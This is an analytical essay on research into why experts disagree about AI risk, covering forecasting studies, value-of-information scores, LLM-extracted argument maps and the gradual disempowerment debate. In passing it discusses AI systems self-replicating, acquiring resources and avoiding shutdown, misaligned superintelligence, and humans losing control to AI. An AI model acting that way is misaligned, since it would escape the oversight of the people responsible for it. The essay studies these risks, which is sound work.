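*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to locate a disagreement about AI without drawing maps. The institute's researchers asked people on both sides which future events would change their minds. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would move them.

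The project had 22 participants. The 11 in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Of the 11 sceptics, two were experts in relevant fields and nine were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting a wide range of events. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This outcome is much narrower than disempowerment, because people could permanently lose their influence and still survive in large numbers.

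The participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs for video calls. Over eight weeks, the median forecast fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how seriously policymakers and the public had begun to take AI, so even this small shift was partly unrelated to the debate. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

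Rosenberg and colleagues worked with participants to come up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out how likely each participant would have to think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen.

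### How the questions are scored

The **value of information** measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of $p$ and a catastrophe a probability of $u$. Their forecast would change to $u_1$ if the event happened and $u_0$ if it didn't. The score is

$$\text{VOI}=p\,K(u_1,u)+(1-p)\,K(u_0,u)$$

$$K(a,b)=a\log_{10}\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_{10}\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

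$K$ is 0 when the forecast doesn't change and grows with the size of the change. An event that would be alarming but is very unlikely gets a low score, because the person expects to learn little from waiting for it. Rosenberg and colleagues also express the score as a percentage of its maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen.

The **value of discrimination** measures how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people, $A$ and $B$:

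$$\text{VOD}=D(u^A,u^B)-\bar p\,D(u_1^A,u_1^B)-(1-\bar p)\,D(u_0^A,u_0^B)$$

Here $D(a,b)=K(a,b)+K(b,a)$, and $\bar p$ is the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of the two people's odds for the event. The score is positive if the two people are expected to end up closer together and negative if they are expected to end up further apart.

### The question that would help most

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This question, in its longer or shorter version, was the most useful one for 49 of the pairs. The table shows the forecasts of the median pair, under the pseudonyms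 Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Probability of such a finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Catastrophe, if there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe, if there is not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if testers found these capabilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. The compromise probability of such a finding is 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points. They seem to have calculated a 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in percentage points.

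Almost all of this small improvement depends on the compromise probability. Under Yael's own probabilities, Yael's expected forecast after learning the answer is still 22.9%, as it must be if Yael's forecasts are consistent. The expected gap shrinks because the score uses a higher probability than Yael's that testers find nothing, and that result would lower Yael's forecast. Blake's forecast would barely change either way.

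Rosenberg and colleagues also ran a calculation that resembles a swap test, keeping the sceptics' conditional forecasts but replacing their probabilities for each event with the concerned group's. This made the median value of the METR question to the sceptics about 120 times as high. If testers found these capabilities, the median sceptic would raise their forecast of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. However, the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% in the concerned group. Much of the disagreement on this question is therefore about whether AI will develop the capabilities, although the two groups' forecasts would still be far apart if it did.

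### Questions that score well without revealing a mechanism

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend. These results are reasonable, since people whose judgement you trust will probably have a good reason for changing their minds. But the questions don't identify that reason, so they are little help to a researcher looking for a disputed causal claim.

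The answer to the question about alignment researchers would also be expected to widen the gap between the groups. If these researchers became much less worried, many concerned participants would too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all.

Another question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants thought a catastrophe would be more likely if this happened, eight thought it would be less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups had members on each side. This split isn't necessarily a dispute about the sign of a causal link, because some of the eight may have taken growth as evidence of safety rather than a cause of it. One concerned participant reasoned that such growth would show that humanity had learned to control very powerful AI. In a causal map, that control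 would be a common cause of growth and safety, with no link between the two.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most participants seemed to answer by considering everything the event would tell them about the world. For example, someone might expect a higher risk in a world with strict AI laws because governments would probably pass such laws only after something alarming had happened. A researcher who entered these answers in a link matrix would get some of the signs wrong.

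The project also found a dispute about timing, which the swap test can't detect because simulated maps don't measure time. Participants estimated the chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. For the period before 2100, however, the medians were 35% and 7.6%. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This question is closer to disempowerment than the one about catastrophe, although some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome.

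With only 11 people per group, the exact ranking of most questions is unreliable. The forecasts also date from shortly after the release of GPT-4 and may not reflect participants' current views. Rosenberg (2025) returned to the limits of adversarial collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*. Most of the questions cover events up to 2030, so it will take several more years to find out whether participants change their minds as they predicted.

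### Getting better questions from interviews

Good questions of this kind are hard to come up with. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested whether structured interviews would help. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this estimate. Sometimes they assumed that an earlier event had already happened. This produced a tree of events, which the researchers turned into 75 forecasting questions.

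McCaslin and colleagues then used forecasts from eight superforecasters to compare 13 of these questions with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular ones. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). This is promising but rests on very few forecasters, all relatively sceptical about AI risk. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because nobody had designed them to be informative about extinction.

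The interview question with the second-highest score is especially relevant to human influence. It asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will take away people's rights or access to essentials on a large scale. Examples include asset freezes that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year and preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question captured 3.55% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with questions about how the chance of extinction would change with each answer.

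### From a disputed link to a useful question

The swap test finds the link that separates two experts' models, but that link may be impossible to observe for decades, and observing it may not change the experts' minds. The forecasting approach finds a question whose answer both experts expect to learn from, though the answer may not explain why they disagree. A researcher can combine the two by using the swap test to choose a link and then writing a forecasting question about it.

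The question for Experts 1 and 2 would be how governments treat workers who have lost bargaining power. Suppose they agree on a list of countries where AI has already reduced workers' bargaining power, and each forecasts whether most of these countries will have strengthened support for displaced workers by a certain date. The forecasts below are invented.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|:---:|:---:|
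| Probability that most countries strengthen support | 20% | 80% |
| Disempowerment, current forecast | 50% | 5% |
| Disempowerment, if they do | 30% | 3% |
| Disempowerment, if they don't | 55% | 13% |

The gap between Experts 1 and 2 is now 45 points. It would shrink to 27 if most countries strengthened support and to 42 if they didn't. At the compromise probability of 50% that most countries do, the expected gap is 34.5 points, a reduction of almost a quarter. This reduction is much larger than Blake and Yael could expect from the METR question, because Experts 1 and 2 make opposite predictions about the event, so either outcome would surprise one of them.

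The choice of countries matters because Expert 1 would also expect the government to support workers where unions are still strong, so finding such support there would not count against her map. The experts should also agree in advance on what counts as support. If a government pays displaced workers but makes the payments depend on their loyalty, Expert 2 might treat this as evidence of a responsive state, while Expert 1 might see it as another way for people to lose influence.

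## What published disputes about AI show

Nobody seems to have published a study that collects and compares individual experts' causal maps of AI's effects on society. A search of preprints found none, although a journal outside the search could have published one. For now, the best evidence of where real experts disagree is what they have said and written in public.

Some research comes close to mapping how experts disagree about AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends causal mapping to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, partly because mapping software could help experts at rival companies work together. It cites a 2021 map by Cremer and Whittlestone, which shows how warning signs of transformative AI affect one another but not how experts' beliefs differ. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) uses a language model to extract a fuzzy cognitive map of 15 concepts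 from a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues. In this map, growth in human cognition increases people's interaction with AI, which in turn reduces human cognition, forming a balancing loop. The study maps only one article, so it can't show a disagreement.

Large surveys of experts usually leave out their causal beliefs. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds of questions. The experts estimated the severity of each kind of harm from AI over five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Their answers can show how much they disagree but not which causal claims they dispute. Five years is also a short time for a gradual loss of influence.

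### Turning interviews into premises

The most detailed study of why people disagree about AI is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). It used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, many of them with AI researchers and company founders. The study covered 491 of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

The models first summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI. From the summaries, they extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. At each stage, DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models worked independently, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types:

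- **Current facts**, including historical ones, such as that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- **Forecasts**, such as that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- **Causal claims**, such as that a personal AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate its user.
- **Evaluations**, such as that contact with real people is preferable to contact with AI.
- **Definitions**, such as that controlling a superintelligence permanently amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine".

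This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, most with four to seven premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the guest left at least one premise unstated. The models filled in these premises on the assumption that the guest's argument was coherent.

About a third of the causal claims were unstated, compared with 9% of the current facts. A researcher who drew a causal map from someone's explicit statements alone could therefore miss many of their links. A model that infers the unstated links may add some that the person would reject, but in an interview the researcher can ask the person which links they believe.

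### Root disputes and derivative ones

Koçak and colleagues then looked for conflicts between optimists and pessimists. On existential risk, they paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same person. The models classified 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs as conflicting, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. On jobs, only 37% of 2,358 pairs conflicted, so most pairs of seemingly opposed conclusions were compatible.

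For each conflicting pair, the models searched for premises that made incompatible claims about the same thing. They then judged whether each of these disputes would disappear if the two people settled another one. Disputes that would disappear are derivative, and the rest are roots. This resembles the swap test, except that the swap test calculates the result from a map instead of relying on a language model's judgment.

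For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage catastrophic risks from AI by developing it gradually, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disputes between them, three of which were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (a forecast)
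- whether well-behaved AIs could counter rogue ones and so make failures recoverable (a causal claim)
- whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to risks that allow no second chance (which the models classified as a dispute about facts)

The models classified the other four disputes as derived from the forecast. One of these classifications is doubtful. LeCun thinks that better AI is also more controllable, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that AI able to modify itself can evade any guarantee of control. Their causal maps would therefore show the link from AI capability to control with opposite signs. This dispute might persist even if they agreed that progress would be gradual. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years, which would be hard even if AI improved slowly.

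### How much a signed map leaves out

The table shows each type of claim's share of the premises and of the root disputes. If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, each type's two shares would be the same. The shares for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four types from the total.

| Type of claim | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disputes | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disputes |
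|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

People mostly disagreed about causes and the future, and much less about current facts. Causal claims were the largest group of root disputes about existential risk and the second largest about jobs, which supports using causal maps. But a map with only plus and minus signs can't represent the other four types, which made up about 60% of the root disputes about existential risk and 62% of those about jobs. These include disputes about how fast AI will improve.

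Even some of the causal disputes wouldn't show up in the maps. LeCun and Yampolskiy might both accept that well-behaved AIs would make the world somewhat safer, and disagree only about whether that would be enough. Their maps would then have the same plus link.

However, a researcher could recover some of the missing disputes by asking more questions. Koçak and colleagues define a forecast as a claim about the future made without a causal explanation. A podcast guest who predicts that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates probably has reasons, but may not mention them unless the host asks. Some of those reasons would be links on a causal map.

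OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will correct itself without deliberate policy. These are causal questions, and a map could show the second as a dispute about whether a balancing loop exists. They also disagree about whether the transition is desirable on balance, and whether it would justify urgent action even if people benefited on average. A map of causes wouldn't show these two disputes. Evaluative disputes like these were rare, making up only 6.7% of the root disputes about jobs.

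Koçak and colleagues also grouped arguments by causal mechanism. The most common mechanism among pessimists about existential risk, found in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. On jobs, 17 optimists argued that automating routine work would move people into higher-level work. Because each mechanism is a sequence of causal steps, a researcher could use it as a draft map. But the map would leave out disagreements among people on the same side.

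### How reliable the percentages are

Two doctoral students checked how well the models extracted the arguments. They extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the November 2025 version, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In the June 2026 version, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments, and neither found anything invented.

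This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. However, the students worked from summaries the models wrote, not the original transcripts. The students also didn't check the later steps, in which the models decided which premises conflicted and which disputes were roots. The percentages in the table depend heavily on those steps. Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another, but two models can make the same mistake.

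Each conclusion appears in many pairs, which causes the same problem as comparing every pair of maps on a panel. Koçak and colleagues therefore resampled conclusions rather than pairs. On existential risk, the causal share was 11.5 percentage points higher among root disputes than among premises (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9). On jobs, the interval ran from 0.4 to 17.3, so the difference could be very small.

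All the data come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and most of the questions. His guests often come from science and technology, and a programme with more trade unionists or political scientists might produce a different mix of disputes. Existential risk is broader than disempowerment, since it includes bioweapons and sudden takeovers by AI. The debate about jobs is closer to the economic part of the disempowerment thesis, but it isn't specifically about whether governments would keep responding to people whose labour they no longer needed.

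### Six links in the disempowerment debate

The best sources on disputes about disempowerment itself are the thesis by Kulveit and colleagues and the arguments of its critics. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes through their claims about the economy, culture and the state, and Kulveit and some of his co-authors reply in the comments. The essay is, by its own description, rough notes from a couple of days' thinking, but the exchange is unusually useful because each side answers specific claims. Jedlička criticises the thesis from the perspective of sociology and the history of technology. In support of the thesis, Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that weakened institutions would make the loss of influence irreversible.

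None of them drew the links below as part of a map. The table restates their arguments as links and lists evidence that could help settle each dispute.

| Link | One view | Opposing view | At issue | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of labour income → state responsiveness | Kulveit and colleagues: minus, because the state needs its citizens less | Jedlička: displaced workers can organise and force institutions to respond | Sign, and the conditions under which it holds | Whether governments strengthen or cut protections after AI displaces many workers, in countries with strong and weak unions |
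| Ownership of capital → human influence | *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*: strong, because income from AI goes to human owners | Kulveit: weaker, because owners depend on the state to enforce their rights | Strength | Whether owners keep real control of their assets when the state wants the money |
| What people want ↔ the culture they get | *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*: people pay for culture, so their wants shape it | Kulveit: culture shapes what people want | Direction | Whether long exposure to AI-made content changes what people choose and pay for |
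| AI alignment → human influence | *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*: strong enough to stop everyone from losing power | Kulveit and colleagues: not sufficient, because AI may serve institutions instead of people | Strength, and the meaning of "alignment" | Whose instructions AI follows when an institution's interests conflict with those of its officials or citizens |
| Competition → harmful delegation to AI | *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*: weak, because a few powerful people can coordinate to keep control | Co-authors of Kulveit: strong, because safety costs performance and coordination is hard | Strength | Whether firms and states keep costly human checks after a rival drops them |
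| Weakened institutions → recovery of human influence | Sahoo: recovery becomes infeasible once institutions lose too much capacity | *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*: gradual change leaves time to respond, with AI's help | Existence of a point of no return, and timing | How often, and how quickly, public bodies rebuild expertise they have lost |

Only the first of the six disputes is mainly about a link's sign. Three involve a link's strength, so maps with only plus and minus signs could make the two sides appear to agree.

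### Workers, owners and the state

Jedlička gives examples to support the view that workers would resist. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers took action in 2023 to demand protective rules on AI. Many of the workers AI might displace are highly skilled, which could make it easier for them to organise.

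These examples are better evidence that people resist than that governments respond. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressing unrest can strengthen those already in power. People whose livelihoods depended on AI might also form a political bloc to defend it. The European Union has a stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security than the United States, so the sign of the link may depend on the country. Experts who agree about each country could therefore give opposite answers when asked about "the state" in general.

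*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mostly accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose labour had no economic value, but argues that the result would be extreme concentration of power among company executives, officials and owners of capital, not the disempowerment of everyone. Expert 1's map couldn't show this dispute because it has only one concept for human influence. A researcher would need to split that concept into the influence of most people and the influence of leaders and owners. In the essay's view, only the first would fall, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that both could.

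On economics, the essay argues that people will still own capital even if nobody earns a wage, and that AI can invest it for them. It adds that if AIs earned wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it. Kulveit replies that taxes and property rights both depend on the state, so people would rely even more on the state when it has less reason to listen to them. He also points out that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although the King has little say in how it is collected or spent.

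Another reply notes that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three leading AI companies. That example is weaker now because Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). But being allowed to buy shares doesn't help people who have no savings to invest, so the listing does little to settle who would keep their influence.

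The dispute about culture is harder to show on a map. The essay predicts that human consumers will limit how far culture can drift from what is good for them, because producers need customers. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what customers want, and gives the example of anonymous social media accounts with almost no money that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Both effects could be real, in which case they form a loop and the two sides disagree about which effect is stronger.

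### Alignment and competition

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the thesis either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. Its guess is that all humans being disempowered even though technical alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

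Part of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit takes it to mean that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks disempowerment could happen even if AI were aligned in this sense. If "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he would agree that the thesis depends on misalignment.

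Agreeing on a definition would narrow the dispute without ending it. The essay's author still considers disempowerment by AI that meets the weaker standard much less worrying than power-seeking AI. The remaining disagreement is about whose interests AI would serve. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the state as a whole, while officials approve its decisions but have no real power. The essay's author asks why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

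This matters for Expert 3's map, which has a plus link from AI reliability to human influence, where reliability means that AI does what its users intend. If the user is a ministry rather than a citizen, reliable AI could give the ministry more influence and citizens less. A researcher should specify whose intentions the AI follows before asking experts about the link's sign.

The essay's author also doubts that competition would force powerful people to give up control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders have strong selfish reasons to stay in power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. The opposing argument is that cautious AI may perform worse, so anyone who insists on caution falls behind. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that leaders might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Even if they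 all wanted to cooperate, they might not agree on how to share the gains.

The essay also gives its author's best case for the other side. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of influential people, too many to coordinate easily. Countries can't verify each other's AI systems because that would require sharing training data and code. The author found the scenario more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely. An interviewer could likewise ask a panel of experts to make the strongest case for a link they reject, which may reveal which conditions would change their minds.

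Evidence about competition may appear before AI can replace people completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI. If such teams produced work that fitted human values less well but still won because they were more efficient, competition would already be working against people. A researcher could look for this by comparing how well the teams perform with how closely their work reflects what the people in them want.

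### Disputes about speed

People can also agree about every link and its sign but disagree about which process will be faster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the difference between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control it as

$$G(t)=C_{\text{AI}}(t)-C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ is what AI systems can do at time $t$ that has serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ is how well developers, governments and other institutions can monitor, limit and stop them. The gap widens if capabilities grow faster than control. Two experts could both expect capabilities and control to improve, and disagree only about whether the gap will grow or shrink. They can't use the formula to settle this, because neither quantity has an agreed scale. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a wider gap isn't necessarily dangerous if existing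 safeguards have enough margin.

Sahoo and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagree about whether people would have time to recover. The essay argues that a slow process would let people understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. It adds that millions of AI systems could spend years working on alignment, at more than a hundred times human speed, before disempowerment had gone far. It concludes that it makes sense to leave much of the work until later.

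Sahoo thinks people would first lose the ability to respond. In this account, governments move money and experts from long-term planning to whichever crisis attracts the most attention. They rely more on AI because human deliberation seems slow and expensive, and people then lose the practice they need to challenge AI's decisions. Eventually, rebuilding that ability would cost more than institutions were willing to spend.

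In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With safeguards that let people contest AI's decisions and that reserve attention for high-impact problems, this takes 25 to 35 years. If a public backlash took 22 years to produce strict limits on AI, the limits would come too late without the safeguards but in time with them, even though the causal links would be the same. These time ranges come from the model's assumptions, not from data about real institutions, so they are not evidence of when this would happen.

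Sienicki and Sienicki set out what it would take to show that a loss of influence is permanent. Evidence that people are delegating more decisions isn't enough, because they may still be able to reverse those decisions, replace the AI or reform the institutions that use it. Each step from delegation to a permanent loss needs its own argument. A map that ended with a single link from delegation to disempowerment would combine these steps, so experts who disagreed about whether people could regain influence might appear to disagree about delegation.

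The order of events may also be uncertain. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological breakthrough, possibly before it happens. This could slow or redirect AI, or interrupt gradual disempowerment after many years of apparent calm. None of the three invented experts could express this view, because their list of concepts doesn't include expectations about AI. A researcher could add "public alarm about AI" to the list and ask each expert how many years its effects would take. The researcher could then at least distinguish experts who reject the possibility of a backlash from those who think it would come too late.

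### Disputes about values

In November 2026, heads of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) says the report described some people at Anthropic as believing that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

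Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro reports, he also wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. This is a claim about values, because it rejects the trade even if AI would make government more efficient and secure. Two people with identical causal maps would predict the same effects from handing decisions to AI, including how much influence people would lose, but they could still disagree about whether the benefits were worth it.

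The public statements don't show how deep this dispute is. Amodei, Wang and Altman run competing companies, and all three spoke against giving up human control. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. The clearer disagreement over values is between these public positions and the view Mills attributed to some Anthropic staff.

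This debate is also partly about causes. Amodei opposes letting AI govern people but thinks it is often desirable to let it do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Ya Libnan reports that he would still consider slowing some uses to limit job losses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society because they delegate so many separate tasks. Someone who accepts their argument would draw a strong link from automating tasks to losing self-government, even if they shared all of Amodei's values.

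*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent and AI might get them more of what they want. Whether this is a dispute over the sign of the link from delegation to human influence depends on what "influence" means. Delegation could increase influence if it means getting the outcomes people want, but reduces it almost by definition if it means people making the decisions themselves.

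The same kind of dispute appears in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that talking to AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measured benefits, but he questions whether a relationship with AI can be as valuable as one with a person. Koçak and colleagues found that about a third of the disputes in this debate were about evaluations. Evaluations made up a smaller share of the premises, although the difference could be due to chance.

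Disputes about disempowerment may resemble this debate more than the one about existential risk. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, so they have little reason to argue about its value. But people disagree about whether it would be acceptable to be healthy and rich while no longer making the important decisions. So the low share of value disputes in the existential risk debate is a poor guide to disputes about disempowerment.

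To separate the two kinds of dispute, a researcher could replace "human influence" with two concepts: how much say people have in decisions, and how well the results match what they want. Each expert would draw a link from delegation to each concept. The researcher could then ask each expert whether they would accept a future in which people had better results but less say, and would record the answers beside the map, not in the link matrix.
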